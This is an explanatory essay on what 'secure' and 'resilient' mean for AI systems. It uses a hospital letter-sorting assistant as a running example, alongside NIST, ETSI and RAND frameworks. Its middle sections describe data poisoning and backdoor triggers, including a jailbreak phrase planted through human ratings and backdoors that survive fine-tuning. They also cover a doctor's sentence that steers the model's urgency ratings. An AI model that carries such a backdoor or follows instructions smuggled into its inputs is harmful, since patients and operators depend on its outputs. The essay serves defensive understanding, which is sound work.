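# Defining security and resilience for AI systems

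## What security means for computers, and how an AI model is made

Computer security is the protection of computers, and the information on them, against people who would read, change or block it without permission. Its vocabulary developed around files, databases and networks, and it centers on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Governments, standards bodies and researchers now apply the same vocabulary to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. They disagree about what the words mean for these systems. Some call an AI system secure if no outsider can break into it or steal it. Others want the system to keep giving correct answers while somebody tries to fool it, or want assurance that nobody secretly altered it before it reached its users. "Resilient" usually adds that the system withstands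 trouble and recovers from it. To tell these meanings apart, a reader needs to know what confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for an ordinary computer, and how developers make a modern AI model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code defines information security in *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the law on the security of federal agencies' information. The term means protecting information and information systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" to provide confidentiality, integrity, and availability. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity (the information is what it purports to be) and nonrepudiation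 (whoever sent or approved it cannot later deny it). Availability means timely and reliable access to and use of information.

Congress enacted that section in 2014. Ten years earlier, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), known as FIPS 199, had turned its predecessor into a working rule for agencies. Under the standard, an agency rates its information and systems as low, moderate or high for each property separately, according to the harm that a loss would do. A loss of confidentiality is an unauthorized disclosure, and a loss of integrity is an unauthorized modification or destruction. A loss of availability, in the wording preserved in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, is a disruption of access to or use of information or a system. In the table reprinted in the California Department of Technology's *FIPS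 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2019), low covers a disclosure with a "limited adverse effect" on an organization's operations or assets, or on individuals. Separate ratings make sense for information such as a public page of emergency telephone numbers, which contains nothing secret but could lead to a death if one digit were wrong.

The international vocabulary is slightly different. ISO/IEC 27000 introduces the family of standards that organizations use to manage their information security. Its 2018 edition, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020) reissued as a national standard, briefly defines all three properties. Two of the definitions depend on authorization. Confidential information does not reach unauthorized people, entities or processes, and available information is accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity. Integrity is the "property of accuracy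 and completeness", with no mention of permission. So a clerk who is authorized to edit a patient's record but enters the wrong blood group has damaged its integrity in the ISO sense. The case is less clear under the American definition, because the clerk's access was authorized even if the change was improper. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 27000* (2025), the European draft of the next edition, kept these wordings, although ISO (2026) no longer treats the finished edition as a terminology document.

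These definitions assume that someone has already decided who may do what. "Unauthorized disclosure" means nothing without a list, or at least an understanding, of authorized readers, and even the ISO definition of integrity requires someone entitled to decide what an accurate record contains. Congress's definition of an "incident" goes a little beyond permission. It covers events that jeopardize one of the properties without lawful authority, and also violations of acceptable use policies, which a person with a valid login can commit.

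The definitions also depend on a known correct state for comparison. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that published FIPS 199, defines *data integrity* as the property that nobody has altered data without authorization "since it was created, transmitted, or stored". The correct state for integrity is therefore an earlier version of the same data. For availability it is an agreed level of service, and for confidentiality it is a record of who was supposed to have the information.

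The general texts contain much less about the adversary. An adversary model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they know. The 2018 ISO vocabulary defines "attack" as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization, but it doesn't cover who might attempt this. The 2025 draft lists human error, fire, flood and climate change alongside espionage and sabotage. Whoever protects a particular system therefore has to supply the adversary model, and whether the system counts as secure depends on that model. For example, disk encryption keeps patients' records confidential from a thief who takes a switched-off laptop, but not from a colleague who knows the password.

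### Hashes and signatures

Engineers can test exactly whether a single file is still in its correct state by using a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any length and computes a number of fixed length, the hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For a file that contains only the five letters "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the hash begins 185f8db3, and the remaining digits change just as thoroughly. Changing one character in a file of a thousand gigabytes has the same effect on its hash.

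A cruder check, such as numbering the letters of the alphabet and adding them up, would catch many accidental changes. For "hello" the sum is 8 + 5 + 12 + 12 + 15 = 52. But "holle" also adds up to 52, and an attacker can always make a second change that cancels the first. Different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist too, because there are more possible files than hashes. But SHA-256 was designed to make them hard to find, and nobody knows a practical way to do it. Trying files at random until one matches a given hash would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, a 78-digit number.

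Comparing a file's hash with a reference hash reliably detects tampering only if the attacker cannot change the reference hash. Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this file and that the file has not changed since.

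The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs its copies of the statute quoted above. The copy of § 3552 from March 12, 2026 carries the name of the Superintendent of Documents and an attestation that nobody has altered the document since the Office disseminated it. The attestation covers only changes made after dissemination. If a typist had dropped a word before then, the signature would still verify. A signature made with a stolen private key would also verify. Developers can sign the files that make up an AI model in the same way, though it is harder to say how much a signature proves about a model.

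### From collected data to a working model

Suppose a hospital group receives 2,000 referral letters a day and uses an AI assistant to sort them by department and urgency. The assistant is right on 97% of them, so it sorts 60 a day incorrectly. To build it, the group's engineers downloaded a base model, also called a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data for other people to build their own systems on. They then trained it further on the hospital group's own letters.

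*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes how such a model is made. Developers first collect data, mostly from a wide range of public internet sources. Citing earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, the taxonomy states that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the most efficient use of computing power. A person reading five tokens a second without stopping would need about 70,000 years to read them all.

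Next comes pre-training. The model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that go into them. They start out random. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token and measures the error. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly larger value would have made the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a small step in the better direction:

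new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After enough repetitions, the weights encode general patterns of the language and much of what people have written in it. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions, and it may have learned tendencies that its developer does not want.

Post-training deals with that. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the sequence with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. People write examples of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model on them. People also compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Developers have since added other steps, but they still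 train the model broadly before shaping its behavior.

The developer may publish the finished weights for anyone to download, or keep them private and let customers query the model over the internet. Either way, a customer can often fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for one task. The hospital's examples are old referral letters, each labeled with the department that should have received it. In the last step, deployment, the engineers connect the model to the incoming mail and to the departments' work queues. Different organizations usually carry out different stages, and the hospital directly observes only the fine-tuning and deployment.

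Each stage gives an attacker something to go after.

| Stage | What someone could steal | What someone could alter | What someone could make unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Private or licensed records in the collection | Web pages and documents before or after collection | The sources, or the stored copy |
| Pre-training | Training code, unfinished weights | Training code, the software libraries it calls, the weights | The computing cluster |
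| Post-training | Example answers, ratings, the reward model | The answers and ratings | The cluster, or the platform on which people rate answers |
| Release | Weights that the developer meant to keep private | The file on its way to the customer | The download site or the query service |
| Fine-tuning | The hospital's letters | The letters, or the department recorded for each | The hospital's training machines |
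| Deployment | Incoming letters, the fine-tuned weights | Incoming letters, the weights on the server | The sorting service |

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has protected a database, but some of it would not. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that extract pieces of a model's training data using only queries, and encryption during training does not prevent them. If the hospital's model has memorized parts of its old letters, someone with access to the model may be able to learn private information about patients. (Researchers on such attacks tend to say "privacy" where people in computer security say "confidentiality".) An attacker can also reduce a model's availability by sending inputs that require an unusual amount of computation, which slows the model down for everyone else.

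### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The column of alterations includes data poisoning, which means inserting or changing training examples to alter what a model learns. The size of training datasets makes this feasible. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what later users download. Post-training is also vulnerable because developers collect ratings and example answers from many people. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly or offers others a model built to be malicious from the start.

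Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which someone will probably notice. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In one standard example, an image classifier works normally unless a picture contains a small square of white pixels, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a phrase planted through the human ratings worked as a universal jailbreak, lifting the model's restrictions on whatever the user asked for next. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the odd behavior and become suspicious. The attacker also has to be able to present the trigger once the model is in service. This is easy with the hospital's assistant, because anyone who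 can send a referral letter can put a phrase in it.

Suppose a backdoor in the hospital's model sends every letter with a certain phrase to the routine pile, and two urgent letters a day contain the phrase. Daily errors rise from 60 to 62, and accuracy falls from 97% to 96.9%. If mistakes occur independently, the number of daily errors already varies with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.97 × 0.03), or between seven and eight letters. A manager who watches the accuracy figure would therefore not notice the two extra errors.

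The hospital also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived a customer's fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training. These results show that a model can contain a backdoor even if its last round of training data was clean, though they don't show that every backdoor will persist.

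### Why the weights do not read like source code

If a programmer had written the sorting assistant by hand, its source code might contain a line that marks any letter with the words "chest pain" as urgent. A reviewer who found another line that sends one clinic's letters to the routine pile would know what it does and could ask who put it there. Code review is far from perfect, because programs can run to millions of lines and a determined author can disguise a bad line. But each instruction has a fixed meaning, and the reviewer can work out what a branch of the program does without seeing the input that triggers it.

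A file of weights has no such lines. It is a list of numbers, and what each one does depends on the others and on the input. Suppose *a* is 1 if a letter contains a certain word and 0 if it does not, and *b* is the same for another word. One unit of a model computes *a* + *b* − 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With either word alone the sum is −0.5, so the output is zero. With both words the output is 0.5. The unit responds only to the pair, which is how a trigger works. A reader can see this from the numbers 1, 1 and −1.5, but only because *a* and *b* are labelled. In a large model, the inputs to nearly every unit are the unlabelled outputs of many other units, and the response to a trigger may be spread over many weights that also help to sort ordinary letters.

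So people mostly find out what a model does by running it, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences of ten tokens, and a referral letter is much longer. An attacker picks a trigger sequence that testers are unlikely to try. Researchers also have methods for examining weights directly, but the results are still disputed.

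The hospital can compute the hash of the model it downloaded and check that it matches the developer's. A match confirms that the hospital has exactly the weights the developer released, but not how the model will respond to a letter that contains the trigger. Once the hospital fine-tunes the model, the weights legitimately change, so the old hash no longer matches and the developer has no reference hash for the new file.

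## Security as protection against unauthorized access

The weights of the hospital's sorting model, the old referral letters and the training code are all stored as files. An attacker has to copy a file to steal the model, or write to a disk to replace it. On this view, an AI system is an information system with some new assets, and it is secure if nobody can read, change, block or use those assets without permission. The hospital already employs people to protect its patient records in this way.

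The case for this view is mostly practical, because people can set permissions in advance and check them afterwards. An administrator decides which accounts may open the weights, and the server records each account that does. A tester with an ordinary staff login can try to open the file and see whether it opens. These checks don't require anyone to understand what the weights do, which hardly anyone can tell by reading them.

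Some of the new assets are easier to guard than the old ones because they are large. A password can be stolen in an instant, but a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. If outbound traffic from the server is limited to one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 39 hours to copy the model, which gives the security staff a fair chance of noticing.

### The wording of NIST's framework

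The best-known official US wording of this view comes from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, dated January 2023 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) states that AI systems "may be said to be secure" if they can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability "through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". This wording specifies both the properties to maintain and the means of maintaining them.

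NIST narrows the goal of security by specifying how a system must achieve it. Of the six threats in the U.S. Code's definition of information security, NIST's definition includes only unauthorized access and use. This usually makes little difference, since a person who alters a file without permission must first gain access to it. But suppose a flood knocks out the hospital's main server and a second one in another building takes over. The backup server keeps the hospital's sorting service available without any mechanism against intruders. NIST covers such cases under "resilient", its word for systems that withstand unexpected adverse events.

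The word "use" in the definition can be read narrowly or broadly, and the chapter does not make clear which reading NIST intended. On the narrow reading, unauthorized use means use by someone with no right to operate the system at all. On the broad reading, it also covers a clerk with a valid login who gets the sorting assistant to write her private letters, if hospital policy forbids that. The broad reading would extend the definition well beyond break-ins and make almost any forbidden request a security matter.

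The text around this sentence describes security more broadly. NIST lists as common security concerns adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data through the points where users query a system. Of these, only the theft resembles a conventional breach, and even then the thief may have a paid account. A person who sends the hospital a crafted letter needs no access that the hospital hasn't already given. In the next paragraph, NIST writes that security "includes resilience" and covers protocols to "avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks". This definition is considerably broader, although NIST also calls security and resilience distinct. A vendor could cite the page to call a system secure because its access controls are good, and a critic who has just fooled the model could cite it to call the same system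 insecure.

NIST is revising the framework but has not yet replaced its passage on security. Under the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice at the head of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). None of these topics appears in the passage on security. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core structure and expected only "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

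At least one outside website has announced a version 2.0, but in August 2026 NIST's own notice, above the 2023 text, still described the revised version as in progress. NIST has also changed its vocabulary, which affects searches for news of the revision. Its topic page on AI, last modified on September 30, 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A federal instruction that NIST quotes on another page requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so an "SI system" in a recent NIST document is just an AI system.

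### Old controls for new assets

The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity". The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until September 30, 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Much of the ETSI standard would also suit ordinary software, such as a payroll database. Organizations must keep an inventory of their assets, track versions, and identify suitable access measures for models, data, training pipelines and query interfaces. System operators must log what the system and its users do. Developers that offer outside customers a query interface must apply controls such as query rate limits, which slow attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers. Developers must also publish hashes for the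 model components they pass on. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that they log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's input.

The three properties apply to these assets with little adjustment. In the table, which uses the hospital's assistant as the example, something counts as a loss only if somebody acted without permission.

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
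|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider reads the old referral letters | An intruder changes the department recorded for a letter | Ransomware locks the letters before retraining |
| Weights | A competitor copies the fine-tuned model | An intruder replaces the file on the server | An intruder deletes the file and its backups |
| Code | The training scripts leak | An intruder alters a software library that the scripts call | An attacker blocks the code repository |
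| Prompts | A stranger reads the standing instructions or an incoming letter | An intruder edits the standing instructions | An attacker stops letters from reaching the model |
| Outputs | A stranger reads which patients the model marked urgent | An intruder changes a routing decision after the model has made it | An attacker cuts the link to the departments' work queues |

Suppose instead that the model itself sends a letter about chest pain to dermatology. The table has no cell for this mistake, because nobody tampered with the decision between the model and the work queue. The ISO wording, "accuracy and completeness", could arguably cover it. Under a definition based on permission, the mistake is a matter for quality control, and many security engineers would say it belongs there.

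ETSI also goes beyond the table in places. One provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Another includes the warning that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organization applies its controls. ETSI therefore places AI security under cybersecurity by calling it a "subset of cybersecurity", but does not limit it to preventing unauthorized access.

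*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is one of two NIST projects that build on the agency's existing security guidance. The preliminary draft was open for comment until January 30, 2026. It has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the security of an AI system as such. The profile adds AI-specific priorities to the categories of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and replaces none of them, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. NIST deliberately avoids a narrow definition of "AI" so that the profile covers any system with AI capabilities, from a recommendation engine to a language model.

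The other project, the control overlays, is a better test of whether existing controls are enough. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it adapted to one kind of system. To build one, NIST staff match the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues with controls in the catalog, according to an annotated workshop outline (NIST, 2026). They identify the controls that an organization should already have if it rates its system as moderate under FIPS 199, and then tailor the selection to a particular use. The outline's use cases are a model that predicts machine failures and one that screens job applicants.

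One of the controls is least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the rights it needs. In the tailored version, the organization determines the minimum rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", so models are now among the things that hold access rights. The outline's summary table contains eleven examples of tailored controls. NIST plans to change the explanatory discussion for all eleven and, for one, also change a value that each organization sets for itself. The table marks no change to the requirements themselves.

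This is reasonable evidence that the controls exist, though NIST chose the eleven as illustrations and asked reviewers to look for gaps that need new controls. The longer list of candidates includes output filtering and differential privacy (adding random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person). Both protect information from people who are allowed to query the model, which an access list cannot do, so the catalog is already broader than the AI framework's definition of "secure".

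The overlays are also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal 2026, then moved the target in its January outline to the third quarter, which ended in June. In May, the publication list of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained only the attack taxonomy, and in August the January outline was still the newest overlay document in the project's news. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It is also revising the taxonomy the overlays build on. In November NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software, so NIST will probably have to redo some of the matching.

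### Who is responsible

Supporters of the access view also claim that it makes responsibility clear. For most of its principles, ETSI names the parties to whom they mainly apply. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator runs it, and a data custodian controls permissions and the integrity of the data. The hospital group is an operator because it runs the assistant, a developer because it fine-tuned the model, and a data custodian because it controls the referral letters. It therefore can't treat a leak of those letters as the base model developer's problem.

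Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies share the machines. NIST's draft SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centers, treats security in a shared data center as a joint duty of the operator, the tenants and the owners of the models. According to another law firm's account, Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft puts more emphasis on the operators' obligations for particular measures. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. However the duty is divided, the parties can still use the logs to work out whose account was used to gain access, whereas they have no comparable way to trace responsibility when a model simply gives a bad answer.

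### How strong an attacker

A test of access controls shows only that a particular tester did not get in. FIPS 199 ratings do not indicate how capable an attacker to expect, because a system whose loss would be only moderately harmful might still attract a very capable thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organization RAND, provides an adversary model for one asset. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers whom a developer at that level could probably stop from stealing the weights.

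| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major states' intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also stop everyone in the rows above. The steps between levels are large. SL5 is meant to stop an operation with about a thousand skilled people, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The RAND team did not think any developer could reach SL5 at the time, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

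A scale like this makes the claim that a model is "secure" specific enough to dispute. A developer can say that it protects its weights at SL3, and an outside assessor can check for the measures that SL3 requires. The claim is still a prediction about attackers who may never have tried, and the only evidence comes from those who tried and failed. It also addresses theft rather than tampering. Many of the measures that stop a thief from copying the weights would also stop an intruder from overwriting them, but a developer could in principle apply SL5 protections to a model that somebody had already poisoned.

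### Do breaches begin with ordinary weaknesses?

If most attacks on AI systems exploit missing passwords and careless permissions, the access view sets the right priorities even if its definition is incomplete. The most quoted figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

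The 97% figure is limited evidence that missing controls cause breaches, because it covers fewer than a hundred organizations and a missing control may not have been the attacker's way in. Interpreting it also requires the share for organizations whose AI systems were not breached. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, the figure would only reflect how rare such controls were in 2025. The figure is consistent with the claim that ordinary weaknesses matter a great deal, but it can't establish how often they were the initial way in. Companies are also more likely to detect break-ins, which leave traces in logs, than a poisoned training set, which may leave none.

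NIST's work on incidents separates conventional attacks from other harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covered both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may divide its updated guidance the same way, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on the rest. Someone who defends the access view could welcome this division because it keeps the meaning of "security" limited and leaves others to deal with systems that do damage without an intruder's involvement.

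### Material that the developer let in

However, an attacker may not need unauthorized access. For example, the developer of the hospital's base model might download ten million web pages, one of which contains text written to plant a backdoor. The page's owner published it, the site allowed automated downloads, and the developer wanted the text. Every login was authorized and the stored copy matches its hash, so a definition based on unauthorized access would not count this as a security failure. The definition also does not cover harmful data collected without an attacker. A developer who wants as much text as possible may willingly collect false medical advice or instructions for making a weapon.

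The natural reply is to treat data vetting as a control like any other. ETSI partly does this by requiring developers to check and clean data and, if they train on public data, to document its source, how they obtained it and how they use it. NIST's candidate controls for its overlays include one that restricts inputs to trusted sources and another on provenance, the record of where something came from and what people did to it. If a developer's rules allow only vetted pages, an auditor can identify an unvetted page in the training set as a violation, much as they can identify a login by a former employee.

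Documentation works well for tracing poisoned data. ETSI recommends that developers record at least the source of each item, such as its web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose a domain changed hands on March 3 and its new owner planted poisoned text. A developer with these records can tell that a copy collected in February predates the sale and that one collected in April needs a closer look. But the records help only after someone reports the poisoning. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and recommends documentation for that reason.

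Vetting works less well as a way to keep such material out. A reviewer needs to know what an acceptable page contains, and a list of permissions doesn't specify that. A poisoned page that looks harmless will pass review and become authorized data. Defenders of the access view can still answer that the attacker had no permission to change the weights, even if the developer had permission to download the page. That is a fair reading of "improper modification" in the statute, and it would make the poisoning a breach. But it gives the developer no new way to detect poisoning, and it doesn't address the false medical advice, which the developer chose to collect and nobody planted.

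## Security as correct behavior under attack

The poisoned web page counts as a security failure if security depends on what the system does. On this view, an AI system is insecure whenever an attacker can make it misbehave, even if nobody broke in and every stored file is intact. Suppose a doctor discovers that adding one odd sentence to the end of a referral letter makes the hospital's assistant mark the letter as urgent, and he uses this trick to move his patients up the queue. Other patients now wait longer, even though the doctor gained no access to the system, the weights still match their hash, and the server logs show a normal delivery from a known address.

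Language models are especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the weaknesses to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a letter can work as an instruction. They compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Developers can train a language model to give some sources priority over others, but the model still receives everything as one stream of tokens.

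### What NIST counts as an attack

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. One category, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The other categories apply to all the AI systems the taxonomy covers.

| NIST's term | What the attacker brings about | Nearest conventional property |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Other users lose timely and reliable access to the service | Availability |
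| Integrity violation | The system performs badly and produces what the attacker wants | Integrity |
| Privacy compromise | Restricted information leaks, for example about the training data or the weights | Confidentiality |
| Misuse enablement | A user gets around the owner's technical restrictions | None |

The meaning of "integrity" has changed the most. In the U.S. Code, a loss of integrity means that somebody improperly modified or destroyed information. In the taxonomy, an integrity violation is deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker. The doctor's sentence is such a violation, although it changed no stored data. An engineer can detect a conventional loss of integrity by comparing a file with an earlier copy, but detecting this kind requires somebody to compare the system's answer with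 its objective.

The broader meaning has a precedent in information security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates data integrity from system integrity, a distinction it takes from a general guide to information security. System integrity means that a system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation. NIST's definition for AI keeps the intended function but leaves out the reference to authorization.

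An AI system can become unavailable through a conventional outage, or through poisoning that makes a model wrong so often that nobody can use it. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security give the example of an attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate messages. The filter still runs and responds on time, but its answers are wrong. They remark in a footnote that the prevalent attacks on availability "are the result of a large-scale violation of integrity" in the system's output, but that the field has widely adopted the practice of calling them attacks on availability.

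The boundary between an integrity violation and an availability breakdown is a matter of degree. An attacker who makes the hospital's assistant missort two extra letters a day has violated its integrity. If 1,000 of the 2,000 daily letters go to the wrong department, the staff will switch the assistant off, and the attack has become an availability breakdown. Vassilev and colleagues give no threshold for this change, and they list data poisoning under both headings.

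Privacy compromise is closer to its conventional counterpart, a breach of confidentiality, because in both cases restricted information reaches the wrong people. But an attacker can compromise privacy without seeing any records. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If the developer trained the model on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's data was included reveals that they have the disease.

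Misuse enablement has no conventional counterpart because the attacker may be a customer who is authorized to use the system. The customer gets around restrictions that the owner built in, such as safety training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under NIST's definition, these restrictions must be technical, so a clerk who only ignores a rule in the staff handbook has not attacked the system.

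The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only deliberate interference. It excludes failures caused by flawed design or inaccuracy, so the 60 letters the assistant missorts on a normal day are not security failures.

### The highest probability of misbehavior

The behavioral view can be written as a formula:

R = max<sub>a ∈ A</sub> Pr[ M(a) ∉ S ]

*M* is the whole system, including the weights, any filters and the software around them. *A* is the adversary model, the set of every attack *a* that the stated adversary can mount, including doing nothing. *M*(*a*) is what the system does under that attack. *S* is the specification, the set of acceptable behaviors, and ∉ means "is not in". Pr denotes probability, which is needed because a model's output is often partly random and an attacker may not control everything else that happens. *R* is the highest probability, over all attacks in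 *A*, that the system's behavior falls outside *S*.

Suppose the adversary can only send letters, and has three options. The assistant incorrectly sorts 3% of ordinary letters, 5% of letters with spelling mistakes, and 90% of letters containing the odd sentence. *R* is 90%, even if nobody has used the sentence yet. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless, because an attacker who knows about the sentence has no reason to try the other options.

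Qi and colleagues make the same point about rare failures. Engineers who worry about accidents can estimate how often each kind occurs and concentrate on the common ones. But an attacker may be able to take a failure that would happen by accident once in a million cases and trigger it every time. At 2,000 letters a day, the hospital would see such an accident about once every 500 days, and could reasonably ignore the problem until somebody learned how to cause it.

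The result depends heavily on *A*. If the adversary can replace the weights, *R* is 100% for every model, so the formula gives careful and careless developers the same score. The result also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each independent try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries, and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. Limiting queries can therefore make a system more secure without changing the model.

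The formula is meaningful only if the specification *S* is fixed in advance, because anyone who can choose *S* afterward can get whichever result they prefer. If *S* contains every possible behavior, *R* is zero and the system counts as perfectly secure, while if *S* contains none, *R* is 100%. The hospital would have trouble specifying *S* because a letter about chest pain in a patient with acid reflux could reasonably go to either of two departments, and two consultants might disagree about which is correct. There is also no list of correct answers for letters that doctors have yet to write.

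Some parts of a specification are easier to write down, such as "never delete a letter" and "never send a letter outside the hospital", and ordinary software can check both. An engineer can estimate *R* for those rules alone, but the estimate doesn't cover urgency.

Even with a good specification, testing gives only a lower limit on *R*. If a tester finds an attack that works 40% of the time, *R* is at least 40%. If she finds none, a better tester may still find one. Designers of encryption can sometimes prove an upper limit, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs. Most defenses are used because they appear to work. Researchers therefore tend to reject a defense after a single successful attack, which would be a harsh standard for a measure against accidents.

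### A game between attacker and system

Cryptographers face a similar problem with codes, and they define security through a game. An imaginary attacker with stated powers plays against the system, and the system is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than a baseline. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, build such a game for AI systems. It runs as follows:

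1. A program collects training data and another trains the model on it, over one or more rounds. If the rules allow, the attacker can look at the unfinished model or change the data in each round.
2. After training, the attacker may be able to examine the finished weights or send the model queries, again depending on the rules.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt. He may also be allowed to choose the context, which is everything else the model receives, such as standing instructions and retrieved documents.
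4. The model produces a result.
5. A predicate, φ, returns "true" if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. The attacker wins if it returns "false".

Villa and colleagues use a further predicate to exclude trivial wins from the game. For example, an attacker who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can, but the wrong answer wouldn't count as a win.

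They then subtract the failures that would occur anyway:

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the system's guaranteed success rate without an attack. If *p* is 90%, the system fails at most 10% of the time without an attack, so an attacker who succeeds 95% of the time has an advantage of 95% − 10% = 85%. The system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker allowed by the rules has an advantage greater than ε. Comparing with a baseline improves on the formula for *R*, which would give a very inaccurate model a bad security score even if no attacker could make the model worse.

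The assistant's 97% accuracy is an average over ordinary mail, but the baseline guarantee *p* is stricter. It has to hold for any efficient program that picks the prompt and context without seeing the model, including one that picks only the hardest letters. Somebody who writes devious letters but can neither inspect nor query the model therefore never has a positive advantage, however malicious he is, because his successes already lower *p*. Many people would call him an attacker, but under this definition the remedy for his successes is a better model.

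The largest assumption concerns φ, which Villa and colleagues call "not implementable", meaning that nobody can write a program that computes it. They also accept that φ depends on the designer's aims. If a developer deliberately builds a model that claims elephants can fly, the claim satisfies that developer's φ. A proof of security in this framework would show that an attacker can't pull the system away from its objectives, whatever they are.

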